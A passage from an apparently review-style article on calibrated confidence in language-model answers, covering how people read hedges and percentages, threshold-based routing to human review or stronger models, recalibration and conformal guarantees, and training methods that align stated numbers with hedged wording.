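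The researchers conclude that the extra hedging doesn't protect Japanese readers. Their risk figure doesn't fully support this, because it covers only answers that sound certain, and GPT-4o gave fewer of those in Japanese. The test also hid the answer itself, so people had to judge by the wording alone and couldn't reject an answer for being implausible. This probably made the wording seem more important than it is in ordinary use.

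### Percentages, diagrams and highlighted words

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, ran an experiment much like Kim and colleagues', but showed uncertainty in numbers and colours instead of hedges. They gave 192 people eight medical questions, with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Each person saw one of four versions:

- the answer alone
- the answer with a bar showing one percentage for the whole response, which the model had stated itself
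- the answer with a diagram of the argument and a percentage for each step
- the answer with uncertain words highlighted in red, based on token probabilities.

| Display | Agreement, right answers | Agreement, wrong answers | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer alone | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 |
| One percentage | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 |
| Percentage for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 |
| Highlighted words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 |

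Highlighting low-probability words in red made people agree with the model more often, by nearly the same amount whether it was right or wrong, possibly because most words had no highlight and so the rest of the answer looked safe. Token probabilities also partly measure uncertainty about wording, so a red word isn't necessarily a doubtful fact.

The diagram didn't change how often people agreed with the model, but it led them to check its answers less. They clicked on a link for 32% of questions, compared with 56% when they saw the answer alone, and they also searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a substitute for checking. With the diagram, people were also less confident in their own final answers.

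Of these displays, the single percentage is closest to showing users a confidence field. It made people slightly less confident in their own answers, but didn't significantly change how often they agreed with the model or checked its answers. The gap between right and wrong answers was narrower in this group, but the differences between displays were not significant. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in all four groups.

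The two medical experiments differed in more than how they expressed uncertainty, so they don't show that hedges work and percentages don't. The people in the later study all had degrees and experience with language models, and many already distrusted AI answers. Without any display of uncertainty, they agreed with the model 67% of the time, compared with 81% in Kim and colleagues' study, so there was less excessive trust to correct. The researchers also didn't adjust the percentages to match the model's accuracy. Some participants noticed that a high score didn't always come with a good answer, and others didn't understand where the scores came from.

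### Helping people decide what to check

Showing evidence may be more useful than showing a score. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports ten experiments in which people judged whether AI-written sentences were true. People relied too much on an AI assistant when it gave a verdict and a confidence score. They did not do so when they saw search results and short extracts of evidence without a verdict. Because the verdict and the score appeared together, the score alone may not have caused the overreliance.

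In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to make confidence scores more useful by turning them into a list of things to check. Their system picks out doubtful details in a long answer and ranks them by priority. For each one, it explains what might be wrong and suggests how to check it. Eighteen people used both this system and a simpler one that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. With each system, they could make up to five checks on an answer before passing it on to a teammate.

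With the simpler labels, people used an average of 1.75 of their five checks on passages that contained no error, compared with 0.13 with U-Lens. With U-Lens, they also finished in 22 minutes instead of 29 and found the work less demanding. They judged the checked passages correctly 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, but the study was small and this difference wasn't significant.

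Both systems used the same method to estimate how well supported each passage was, based on signals from the model that wrote the answer. But U-Lens also looked for problems within sentences and contradictions between statements, so better presentation may not explain all of the improvement. Six of the 18 people worried they would lose sight of the answer as a whole or miss errors that the system hadn't marked.

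### Are percentages ignored, and are hedges too vague?

People who are less comfortable with numbers followed Wintle and colleagues' printed ranges less closely, which partly supports the objection that people ignore or misread percentages. But the participants who saw a percentage with their medical answers did not simply ignore it. One said that a score of around 50% meant having to "really dig" to check the response. Earlier experiments with simpler AI systems had better results. Kim and colleagues cite one in which showing the system's numerical confidence improved people's performance at classifying the sentiment of texts and answering questions. The weak results with language models may therefore be due to poor confidence scores as much as to the format.

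Research on probability words supports the criticism that hedges are vague. How much this matters depends on the decision. Someone choosing which of ten answers to check first only needs to know which are the most doubtful. Hedges can be enough for this, since readers in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments put three levels of wording in the right order. Someone who will act only on answers with at least a 90% chance of being right needs a number, because "very likely" could mean a probability above or below 90%.

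*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) compares how people interpret percentages, category labels and natural language in chatbot answers, and how each affects trust. None of the experiments above shows whether numbers or hedges lead to better decisions, because none gave people the same well-calibrated information in both forms and measured how often they were right.

Hedges can reduce trust even when they improve accuracy. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who saw first-person hedges answered more questions correctly than those who saw none, but were less willing to use the system again (an average rating of 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25). A company that judged hedges by user satisfaction might therefore remove wording that helps its users. The loss of trust might not last, though. Ulmer and colleagues review research on human speakers, which found that confident people are persuasive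 at first but lose credibility when they turn out to be wrong, while trust in people who hedge holds up better. Kim and colleagues' participants used the system only once and didn't learn which answers were wrong until they had finished.

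## What can software do with a confidence score?

A program can act on a confidence score without anyone reading it. The simplest use is to accept answers above a threshold and send the rest to a person. A program can also pass doubtful questions to a stronger model, give confident answers more weight in a vote, or make an agent ask before it acts. A person may notice that a score looks wrong, but a program applies its threshold to every answer, so badly calibrated scores can cause the same mistake thousands of times.

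### Setting a threshold

Suppose a wrong answer costs a company $50 and having a person review an answer costs $5. Assume for now that the reviewer always finds the right answer. If an answer has a chance p of being right, accepting it costs 50(1 − p) on average. This is cheaper than a review when

50(1 − p) < 5, which means p > 0.9.

In general, the threshold is 1 minus the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error.

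The calculation works only if the scores are calibrated. Accepting an answer with a 95% chance of being right costs an average of $2.50 in errors, compared with $5 for a review. But if answers marked 0.95 are right only 80% of the time, accepting one costs an average of $10, twice as much as reviewing it.

The threshold also depends on how accurate the reviewers are. If they get only 90% of cases right, each reviewed answer costs an average of $5 in errors on top of the $5 fee, and the threshold falls to 0.8.

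### Sending answers to human review

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this use of stated confidence with 16 AI agents and 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a CT scan. The study used half the cases to choose a threshold for each agent and the other half to test it. The goal was for at least 76% of final verdicts to be right, assuming human reviewers would be right 90% of the time.

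GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but GPT-5.4 needed human review for 39.2% of its verdicts and Sonnet 5 for only 29.6%. The researchers had chosen thresholds that reached 81% accuracy on the first half of the cases, to leave a margin for chance variation. With cases picked at random, people would have had to review about 48% of them to reach 81%. Both agents' scores therefore reduced the amount of human review, and Sonnet 5's reduced it by about twice as much.

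Some agents offered few thresholds to choose from. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, compared with 36 for GPT-5.4-mini.

Chatrath and colleagues replayed saved results and assumed the 90% figure; no one reviewed the verdicts in this study. Real reviewers may do worse, since they would receive the cases that the agent found hard.

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the company Zefr, used business costs to set a threshold for content moderation in *LLM Performance Predictors*. They based the cost of an error on the revenue lost when customers leave, and estimated that a review costs about 64% as much. By the rule above, software should accept anything with more than a 36% chance of being right. Their own formula counts errors twice, as a cost when missed and a credit when caught, which raises the threshold to 68%. The best thresholds on their validation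 data were near 50%. They report a better trade-off between accuracy and cost than with existing methods, but they tested on labelled datasets, not live traffic.

A program can also use two thresholds. *When to Trust the Map* (2026) describes a system that matches software vulnerabilities to types of attack on cars. The system confirms high-scoring matches automatically, sends those with middle scores to an analyst and holds back the rest.

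A high accuracy target can leave few answers that software can accept without human review. *Pinocchio* (2026) estimates uncertainty without access to a model's internals. In an illustrative calculation for financial questions, people using its method would have to review 78–79% of answers to reach 95% accuracy, compared with all of them if they chose which answers to review at random.

### Passing questions to a stronger model

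A stronger model can replace the reviewer. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), a fast model judged each item first, and the items it judged with low confidence went to Opus, a larger model. Jev, pplx-decider and the weaker Kev-4B are models built to return probabilities instead of text.

| First model | Test | Share passed on | Accuracy lost compared with Opus alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jev 1.14 | LLMBar | 10% | 1.0 points |
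| pplx-decider 1.2 | LLMBar | 17% | none |
| Kev-4B | LLMBar | 80% | up to 1 point |
| Jev 1.14 | JudgeBench | 60% | 2.1 points |
| pplx-decider 1.2 | JudgeBench | 41% | 2.9 points |
| Kev-4B | JudgeBench | 67% | 5 points |

On LLMBar, running Jev before Opus cut the cost to 15% of that of Opus alone. With Kev-4B, most items still went to Opus, so the savings were much smaller.

The usefulness of a confidence score also depends on the task. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) compares passing on the questions a small model is least sure about with passing on random ones. Choosing by confidence was clearly better for reading comprehension and topic classification. On a set of harder exam questions, it gave no significant advantage for two of the three model families. With half of the questions passed on, accuracy was between 20% and 25%, while a perfect choice of questions would have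 given 33% to 36%.

Software can pass low-scoring questions to a stronger model, but a low score doesn't show whether that model would do better. If both models would get a question wrong, passing it on only adds cost. *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk* (2026) reports a related finding for systems that can have several models work together. A model's stated confidence predicted whether a single attempt would succeed, but not which of the more expensive procedures would help when that attempt was likely to fail.

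The stronger model may also share the first model's mistakes. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) reviews 28 early papers on Jev and similar models. In one of these papers, other judge models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96% of their verdicts on Jev's most confident errors.

### Weighting votes and deciding when to act

When a model answers the same question several times, software can choose the answer with the highest total confidence instead of the one with the most votes. Suppose three samples give 1864 with a confidence of 0.4 each, and two give 1859 with a confidence of 0.9 each. A simple vote would choose 1864, but 1859 has the higher total confidence, 1.8 compared with 1.2. If every answer has a confidence of 0.9, the two methods always agree. Damani and colleagues report that weighting by confidence improved accuracy for their RLCR models.

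An agent can use the threshold rule to decide whether to act or ask, with a threshold for each action that depends on how much worse a mistake would be than asking. If a mistake would be twice as bad as asking, the agent should act when it is more than 50% sure. If the action would delete customer records and a mistake would be 1,000 times as bad as asking, it should act only when it is more than 99.9% sure. A field that holds only whole percentages can't represent that threshold, since 99 is too low and 100 means certainty. A fixed rule to ask before every such action is safer than a threshold.

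Software can use a confidence score to decide when to look something up. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) had a model retrieve documents for trivia questions only when its confidence was low. The model made 58% of the possible look-ups and got 95% of the maximum gain in accuracy. They calculated its confidence from the probabilities it gave "Yes" and "No" when asked whether its answer was correct, rather than from a number it wrote.

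### Correcting the scores with labelled data

A developer who finds that answers marked 0.95 are right 80% of the time can recalibrate the scores. This requires past answers that someone has marked right or wrong. The developer uses them to fit a rule that converts each raw score into a more accurate one. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, describes three common rules:

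- **Temperature scaling** divides the score's log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), by a single number, called the temperature.
- **Platt scaling** multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another, so it can also shift all the scores up or down.
- **Isotonic regression** fits a series of steps that never go down as the raw score rises. It can follow a more complicated pattern of errors, but typically needs more than 1,000 labelled answers.

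The log-odds of 0.95 are 2.94 and those of 0.8 are 1.39, so dividing the log-odds by a temperature of 2.12 turns a score of 0.95 into 0.8. An answer then needs a raw score of about 0.991 for its corrected score to reach the threshold of 0.9, so the program now correctly sends answers marked 0.95 to review.

Recalibration can correct the level of the scores, but it can't rank answers that all received the same score. In Dai and Wang's tests, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave most of its answers a score of 100. Isotonic regression would lower that score to about 79, the percentage of those answers that were right. With a threshold of 90, all of these answers would go to review, and the software still couldn't identify the fifth that were wrong.

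A correction also stops being valid when the model or the inputs change. In one paper in Tang and Zheng's review, recalibration cut Jev's calibration error by more than two-thirds on new reports of car crashes. In another, temperatures fitted on small samples worked unevenly even on new items from the same task, and the best values differed widely between tasks.

A company therefore needs to keep labelling answers after launch. Reviewers normally see only the answers below the threshold, which give little information about errors among the answers the software accepted, so the company also has to check a random sample of those.

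### Guaranteeing an error rate

Recalibration improves the scores but doesn't promise any particular error rate. Conformal risk control chooses a threshold that comes with such a promise. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, studies a version that works as follows:

1. Choose a target error rate for the answers that the system releases, such as 10%, and an acceptable chance δ of missing it, such as 0.1.
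2. Start with the strictest threshold. Calculate the error rate among the n labelled answers that pass it, and add a safety margin because the sample is small. The simplest margin is √(ln(2/δ)/2n).
3. If the total is within the target, try a looser threshold. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.

With 500 labelled answers above the threshold, the margin is about 0.055, so no more than 4.5% of them can be wrong if the threshold is to pass the test. With 150, the margin is just under 0.10, and one error is enough to fail the test.

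If a threshold passes, there is at most a 10% chance that the true error rate of released answers exceeds the target. The guarantee covers the average over all released answers, not any particular answer. It assumes that new questions come from the same source as the labelled ones.

Sometimes the target is out of reach unless the system withholds most of its answers. Let m be the model's error rate before any filtering and a the rate the user will tolerate. If the system releases a share s of its answers, at most a × s of all the answers can be released errors. Even if every withheld answer is wrong, those add only 1 − s. So m ≤ as + (1 − s), which rearranges to

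share withheld ≥ (m − a)/(1 − a).

On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, five models had an average error rate of 0.804, or 196 right answers out of 1,000. If a system must keep errors to 10% of the answers it releases, even perfect confidence scores would allow it to release only those 196 and about 22 wrong ones. It would have to withhold at least 78% of all answers.

Real scores do worse than this limit. Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence signal and target (5% to 20%). The most effective version of the method found a threshold in only 80 of them, but all 80 stayed within their targets on the test data. It found none for Natural Questions. For extracting data into JSON, where the models' average error rate was only 3.3%, it could certify the output without withholding anything.

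The guarantee didn't hold when the data changed. In 16 tests, Kotte chose a threshold on one dataset and used it on another. In 14 of them, the error rate among released answers exceeded the 10% target. The models' error rate on the new data was always at least 40%, so any method would have had to withhold at least a third of the answers to meet the target.

### Why ask the model for a number?

The uses described so far work with any score that ranks answers well, and a model's stated confidence is often not the best one available. Software can also use token probabilities, agreement between repeated samples, or a probe that reads the model's hidden states. In Cook and Song's tests, token probabilities ranked labels much better than stated confidence. Kotte compared six signals, not including stated confidence, and found that agreement between samples was the best on seven of the eight datasets.

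Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* how much information a confidence field can leave out. They had Qwen3-4B solve mathematics problems and fill in a JSON key, `is_confident`, with yes or no. It wrote yes 97.5% of the time. A probe read the hidden states between the answer and the confidence value, and changed later computation when it detected a likely error. Among answers originally marked yes, this changed the value to no for 82% of the wrong ones and 11% of the right ones. The method was less effective on a Gemma model of similar size.

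Probes can also help decide which answers people should check. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tests this on financial questions, with enough reviewers to check 20% of the answers. For Gemma-2-9B, selecting answers with a probe caught 12 percentage points more of the errors than selecting them by the probability the model gave to "true" when judging its own answer. The gain was 7.5 points for Qwen3-8B.

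The first reason to ask a model to state its confidence anyway is that customers of a commercial model can't run a probe and may not get token probabilities. They can still sample several answers, but ten samples cost about ten times as much as one, and Bachar and colleagues consider repeated sampling too expensive for moderation at scale. A stated number adds only a few tokens. Token probabilities also cost almost nothing where they are available.

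Confidence is harder to measure for free-form answers, because token probabilities partly reflect a paragraph's wording, and two sampled paragraphs can agree on one claim and differ on another. Xie and colleagues avoid both problems by asking the model a yes-or-no question and having the software read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" instead of the text. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, the confidence is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75.

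Training also narrows the gap. Xi and colleagues trained a model to state what a probe would have read, so anyone who sees the text gets much of the probe's benefit. Training affects how reliable token probabilities are, too. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B partly on its own correct answers, the average AUROC of its probability-based confidence rose from 0.81 to 0.88, and ECE fell from 0.16 to 0.03. Reinforcement learning and preference training made probability-based confidence less reliable.

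The objection is therefore strongest when a developer prompts a model for a confidence score but could use its weights or token probabilities instead. Someone who can read only the model's text has fewer alternatives. A developer can also combine signals, as Bachar and colleagues did with stated confidence and token probabilities, but in Kotte's tests, combining signals raised AUROC by an average of only 0.004.

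### Models built to return probabilities

When a decision has a fixed set of options, a program can use a model that returns probabilities instead of text. TypeSafe AI released a commercial model of this kind, Jev, in September 2026. The program sends information and a question, and Jev returns a probability for each option, for each level of a rating scale, or for "yes".

TypeSafe AI says it trains Jev to give calibrated probabilities. But *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports that the company publishes no calibration measurements, and *UniJev* (2026) notes that it has not published its full training method either. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues tested Jev independently on 37 datasets in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026). They put the same questions to two ordinary open-weight models and read each option's probability from their next-token distributions. The table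 gives each model's ECE.

| Questions | Jev 1.13 | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-E4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing one option, all answers pooled | 0.028 | 0.063 | 0.208 |
| A single yes-or-no question | 0.052 | 0.113 | 0.123 |
| Many yes-or-no questions about one text | 0.168 | 0.119 | 0.161 |
| Average over 33 datasets | 0.074 | 0.075 | 0.184 |

Jev looks much better than Qwen when all multiple-choice answers are pooled, but three large datasets supply 63% of those answers. When each dataset counts equally, the two perform about the same. Jev was more accurate than Qwen on 27 of the 37 datasets, though its training data may have included some of the test questions.

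Jev's confidence scores were useful for deciding which answers to accept. On messages from bank customers, Jev identified the right type of request 79.7% of the time overall and 96.3% of the time on the half with the highest confidence scores.

Jev did worst when it had to check many labels for one text, such as 28 possible emotions. It gave "yes" an average probability of 21%, although only 4% of the labels applied. Jev answers each question separately, so it can't use the fact that only one or two emotions usually fit. Using 1,000 labelled examples to choose a separate threshold for each label raised the F1 score on unfair contract terms from 0.50 to 0.75. F1 combines the share of unfair terms found with the share of warnings that were correct.

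Cook and Song also found that open models could compete with Jev. On their five datasets, Qwen 3.5 9B nearly matched Jev's AUROC (0.79 compared with 0.80) and had a lower ECE (0.05 compared with 0.09), but Jev was about four percentage points more accurate. In *LLM-as-Jev*, Li and Wagle (2026) likewise found that ordinary models work well as decision models without further training.

Developers have also released open versions. *Type-Safe Decision Frameworks for Agentic 5G Control* (2026) describes two of them. Laya is a small model trained with proper scoring rules. AnyJev adapts an ordinary language model by averaging over different orders of the options, and can then apply temperature scaling fitted to 100 to 500 labelled examples.

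Option names can mislead these models. In one paper that Tang and Zheng review, researchers swapped the names of two options, "yes" and "no", without changing their definitions. Jev's AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.58, although every response was still in a valid format.

A program can use Jev to check an answer written by another model, though Jev can't write one itself. Deußer and colleagues tested a similar task, judging whether a document supports a claim. Jev's accuracy, averaged over supported and unsupported claims, was 79%. Its ECE was 0.128, so a program would still need to correct the scores before accepting claims above a fixed threshold.

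## Can one signal serve both people and software?

Many answers are used by both people and software. For example, a customer reads a support chatbot's reply while a program determines whether to pass the conversation to a member of staff. A developer could ask the model for a confidence score and separately tell it to hedge, but the score and the wording might not match. Alternatively, the developer could have one estimate of confidence expressed as a number for the program and as wording for the person.

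### One answer in three forms

Suppose a model writes four sentences about the bridge from the opening example and is unsure only of the date. With a score for each sentence, the answer looks like this:

| Sentence | Confidence |
| --- | --- |
| Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the Clifton Suspension Bridge. | 0.98 |
| It crosses the Avon Gorge. | 0.99 |
| It opened in 1864. | 0.72 |
| It links Clifton to Leigh Woods. | 0.97 |

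If the four claims are independent, the chance that all of them are right is about 0.68, so a single confidence field would hold 0.68. As hedged prose, the answer would be:

> Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the Clifton Suspension Bridge. It crosses the Avon Gorge. It probably opened in 1864. It links Clifton to Leigh Woods.

| Form | What a program can do | What a person can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
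| Single score | Send the whole answer to review | Be careful, without knowing about what |
| Score for each sentence | Look up only the date, or publish the other three sentences | Find the doubtful date, after reading four numbers |
| Hedged prose | Find "probably" and convert it to a number | See that the date is doubtful, but not how doubtful |

The per-sentence scores give the most information, but a program that has to accept or reject the whole answer needs a rule for combining them. Averaging them gives 0.915, which would pass a threshold of 0.9 even though the answer has roughly a one in three chance of containing an error. Per-sentence scores also can't distinguish between two claims in the same sentence. If the model had written "Brunel designed the bridge, which opened in 1864", the designer and the date would share one score.

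### Training the numbers and rewriting the prose

Liu and colleagues built their two-stage method around per-sentence confidence scores. The first stage, reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback (RLMF), trains a model to score each sentence so that the score matches the model's internal confidence in that sentence. In the second stage, another model rewrites the answer with hedges that fit the scores.

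The model first learns the format through supervised fine-tuning. It then trains on 2,000 questions from PopQA, writing 32 responses to each. The reward for a response is a weighted sum:

| Part of the reward | Weight | What earns it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faithfulness | 12 | Numbers close to the model's internal confidence in each sentence |
| Format | 3 for each of two checks | Every sentence followed by a readable number |
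| Factual calibration | 1 | An average number close to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one |
| Correctness | 1 | A right answer |

The faithfulness reward is the average of 1 − (c − g)² over a response's sentences, where c is a sentence's stated confidence and g is the model's internal confidence in it. As in the earlier studies of faithfulness, g comes from how consistently the model's other responses support the sentence.

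The last two parts of the reward add up to RLCR's reward plus a constant, but faithfulness counts for 12 times as much as either. Suppose the model gives the same wrong one-sentence answer in every sample. The faithfulness penalty is lowest when the confidence score c is 1, and the factual calibration penalty is lowest when c is 0. The combined penalty, 12(c − 1)² + c², is lowest when c is 12/13, or about 0.92. A program that read this score as the chance of a right answer would accept the wrong answer.

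The metacognitive feedback comes from a further question. After each response, the model rates from 0 to 1 how sure it is that its stated confidence matches its internal confidence. Liu and colleagues compare this rating with the share of sentences whose numbers really were within 0.1 of internal confidence, and calculate

Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)².

The training algorithm reinforces a response according to its advantage, which is how far its reward exceeds the average for the same question. If the response's faithfulness is above average, RLMF multiplies the faithfulness part of the advantage by 1 + Z. For example, if three of four numbers are close enough, the actual share is 0.75, so RLMF doubles that part for a model that predicted 0.75 and multiplies it by 1.75 for one that predicted 0.25. Responses with below-average faithfulness get no boost, so the model can't gain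 by writing bad numbers and correctly predicting that they are bad.

The researchers train the model to express confidence in numbers instead of words, partly to avoid the repeated stock hedges that reinforcement learning can produce. This also lets one costly training run serve many audiences, since only the rewriting instructions have to change between, say, a student and a doctor.

The rewriting draws on a large set of hedges, sorted by average human rating into bins 0.05 wide. The rewriting model receives the answer, a description of the audience, and, for each sentence, 20 hedges from the bin that matches the sentence's number. The choice of rewriting model made little difference, but offering only five hedges per bin lowered the faithfulness of Llama's wording from 0.82 to 0.77.

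### Results on ten tasks

The tests covered ten sets of questions, including trivia, science, mathematics and the detection of false statements. The table gives average faithfulness on a revised version of Yona and colleagues' score, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Standard reinforcement learning, numbers | 0.77 | 0.51 |
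| RLMF, numbers | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| RLMF, rewritten with hedges | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Both small models scored higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.70) and GPT-5 (0.61), which relied on prompting alone. Accuracy also rose, from 31% to 41% for Llama and from 55% to 57% for Qwen.

The paper's largest reported improvement over standard reinforcement learning, 63%, was on Qwen3-8B, which standard training made slightly worse. For the other three models tested, the improvement was about 9%. Some of the improvement may come from the extra weight RLMF gives to faithful responses, regardless of the quality of the self-judgement. But in an early experiment, just doubling the weight on faithfulness made the results worse.

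RLMF also seems sensitive to its settings. When numbers had to be within 0.05 of internal confidence instead of 0.1, Llama's faithfulness fell from 0.84 to 0.74 and its accuracy from 41% to 28%.

Liu and colleagues used supervised training on 200 questions from each of the ten tasks, with internal confidence as the target, before reinforcement learning on PopQA alone. They present the results as generalization from a single dataset, but Qwen3-8B's result depended heavily on having seen examples from every task. Without the supervised stage, Qwen averaged only about 0.69, while Llama still scored about 0.8.

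The paper also reports Brier scores, but these compare correctness with the model's internal confidence, not with the numbers it states. A developer setting a threshold on the stated numbers would still have to check how often answers at each stated confidence level are right.

In the human evaluation, three graduate students who work with language models compared RLMF answers on 120 examples with answers from a fine-tuning method that adds hedges through sentence templates. They preferred the RLMF answers at least 95% of the time on every quality they judged. The template method was a weak baseline, however. For example, when asked who produced the film *Compliance*, the template-trained model wrote, "It is quite likely that the producer of 'Compliance' is unknown to me."

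The students judged the answers' style but didn't estimate how likely the answers were to be right or use them to make a decision. The evaluation therefore doesn't show whether RLMF's hedges would help people rely on the right answers and check the wrong ones.

### Correcting the wording with a lexicon

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* starts from a finished answer, so a developer doesn't have to retrain the model that wrote it. It aims for factual calibration, and it treats confidence as a range of plausible probabilities instead of a single number:

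1. **Estimate the confidence.** One way is to sample 20 answers and group them by meaning. If 14 agree, the estimate is a Beta distribution with parameters 14 and 6, a bell-like curve of probabilities with an average of 14/20, or 0.7.
2. **Correct it.** Platt scaling adjusts the average. If answers at 0.7 are right only half the time, the parameters become 10 and 10.
3. **Find suitable hedges.** The system searches a lexicon for the five hedges whose own distributions are closest to the corrected one.
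4. **Rewrite the answer.** A language model works these hedges into the text.

To build the lexicon, the researchers had a model insert each hedge into 20 neutral sentences, such as "The restaurant serves delicious food." Three small language models then rated each sentence three times, giving up to 180 ratings per hedge. The fitted distribution captures both the average rating and how much the ratings vary. Two phrases might both average 0.6 even if one's ratings all fall near 0.6 and the other's range from 0.3 to 0.9.

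Matching the spread makes less sense than matching the average. The spread in the lexicon reflects disagreement about a phrase, whereas the spread of an estimate from repeated sampling depends partly on how many answers the developer chose to sample.

The researchers tested five models on three sets of questions, using 30% of each set to fit the correction. When the starting estimate was agreement between samples, the ECE of the wording fell by 50% on MMLU, 59% on SQuAD 2.0 and 45% on TruthfulQA. A correction fitted on one set also reduced ECE on the others, by 30% to 62%.

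These reductions are relative to answers from a prompt that didn't ask for hedges, so much of the gain could come from expressing any doubt at all. The system also beat a prompt that asked the model to hedge. However, the three models that rated the lexicon also rated the final answers, which makes it easier for the rewritten text to match its targets. Their ratings correlated well with people's on a separate set of hedged statements (0.85), but no human readers rated the rewritten answers.

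The paper also reports a fall of up to 66% in a new measure called faithfulness divergence. Despite its name, this measure compares the wording with the facts, not with the model's internal confidence. It estimates how surprised readers would be to learn whether the answer was right, and it gives better scores to cautious wording. When readers closely agree that a phrase means m, the expected score for a claim with a chance p of being right is approximately

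p × (1 − m)/(2m) + (1 − p) × m/(2(1 − m)).

Lower is better, and for p = 0.9 the lowest value is at m = 0.75. The fall in ECE is therefore better evidence that the method works.

### How models read probability words

Sometimes a program has only the prose, for example when one company's agent reads a report written by another company's agent. The program can use a language model to turn the hedges into numbers, but that model may not interpret them as a person would.

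*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compares the probabilities that 19 models gave for 11 phrases with averages from 20 studies of people. The models collectively put the phrases in the same order as people and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but gave most of the other phrases higher values. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people. So if a person writes that a fault is possible, a program that acts on anything above 50% might treat the fault as more likely than not.

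The researchers also tested how consistently each model converted between numbers and phrases. They gave it a number, asked for a matching phrase, then asked in a separate query what number the phrase meant. On average, GPT-5.5's second number differed from the first by 4.5 points, Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.6, Claude Haiku 4.5's by 15.0 and GPT-5.4 nano's by 26.8, which is worse than the 25 expected from always answering 50. The experiment didn't pass phrases from one model to another, where differences between the models could add to these errors.

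In real text, the claim itself can affect how a model interprets the hedge. Petridis and colleagues cite an earlier study by Belem and others, which found that models gave the same phrase a higher probability when they treated the attached statement as true. A model that interprets another model's "probably" may therefore mix in its own estimate of whether the claim is true. If a program then combines the two models' confidence, it counts that estimate twice.

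*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets the value of each phrase by how well it predicts right answers. The paper first lists 115 phrases with the average human reading of each. Its method, VOCAL, then fits new values to a model's own answers. The table below compares the human readings with the fitted values for GPT-4o on science questions.

| Phrase | Human reading | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
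| --- | --- | --- |
| almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |

Duan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's hedges don't mean what people's do, but the fitted values don't show that GPT-4o interprets "very likely" as 36%. In Petridis and colleagues' test, GPT-4o's second number differed from its first by only 7 points on average. It may interpret the phrase much as people do and still attach it to answers that are often wrong. The value of 0 for "likely" can't be taken literally either, and may come from very few answers.

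Software therefore has to convert hedges to numbers using either human readings, which show what a hedge conveys to a person, or fitted values, which estimate how likely the answer is to be correct. On grade-school mathematics, for example, GPT-4o's hedges had an AUROC of 0.41 with the human values, worse than chance, and about 0.6 with the fitted ones. Values fitted to one model also worked fairly well on other models' answers to science questions, with AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.72. But fitting requires labelled answers, and a developer who has those and controls the prompt could instead ask the model for a number and use the labels to correct it.

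### When the number and the wording disagree

If a model writes 0.9 in a confidence field and "might" in the sentence, a program will accept a claim that a person would doubt. Direct measurements of this mismatch are scarce, but several results suggest that it is common when models aren't trained to keep the two consistent. In Tao and colleagues' tests, the smallest Qwen3 model's wording separated right answers from wrong ones much better than its numbers did, so the two must have ranked many answers differently. Xi and colleagues found that even two confidence scores in the same response often differed widely after ConfTuner's training.

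Deriving the wording from the number should help the two agree, but the published averages don't show by how much. For Llama, RLMF's numbers differed from internal confidence by an average of 0.16, and the rewritten wording differed from it by 0.18. The average gap between the number and the wording could therefore be as small as 0.02 if the errors always went in the same direction, or as large as 0.34 if they always went in opposite directions. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* comes closer to a direct test by correlating the target confidence with the confidence its judges saw in the final text. The correlation was markedly higher when the rewriting model received hedges from the lexicon than when it received only the target distribution and chose its own hedges.

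People and software can also receive different estimates if the hedge is chosen before the score is corrected. Suppose a model states 0.95, a rewriting model turns this into "almost certainly", and the developer's software then corrects the score to 0.8. The program uses the corrected score, but the person still reads "almost certainly". Choosing the hedge after the correction avoids this. A developer can also have a judge model rate how confident the finished wording sounds and reject any sentence whose rating is too far from its score.

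### The case for separate channels

A shared estimate is only useful if people and software need the same thing from it. A program that accepts or rejects answers needs the chance that they are right. RLMF's numbers mainly track how consistently the model answers, which is a poor substitute when the model repeats a misconception. In one of the paper's examples of good alignment, the model responds that it doesn't know who wrote the film *Blackball* and gives that sentence a confidence of 0.38. A program that reads only the number can't tell that the model gave no answer, which a person would see from the sentence.

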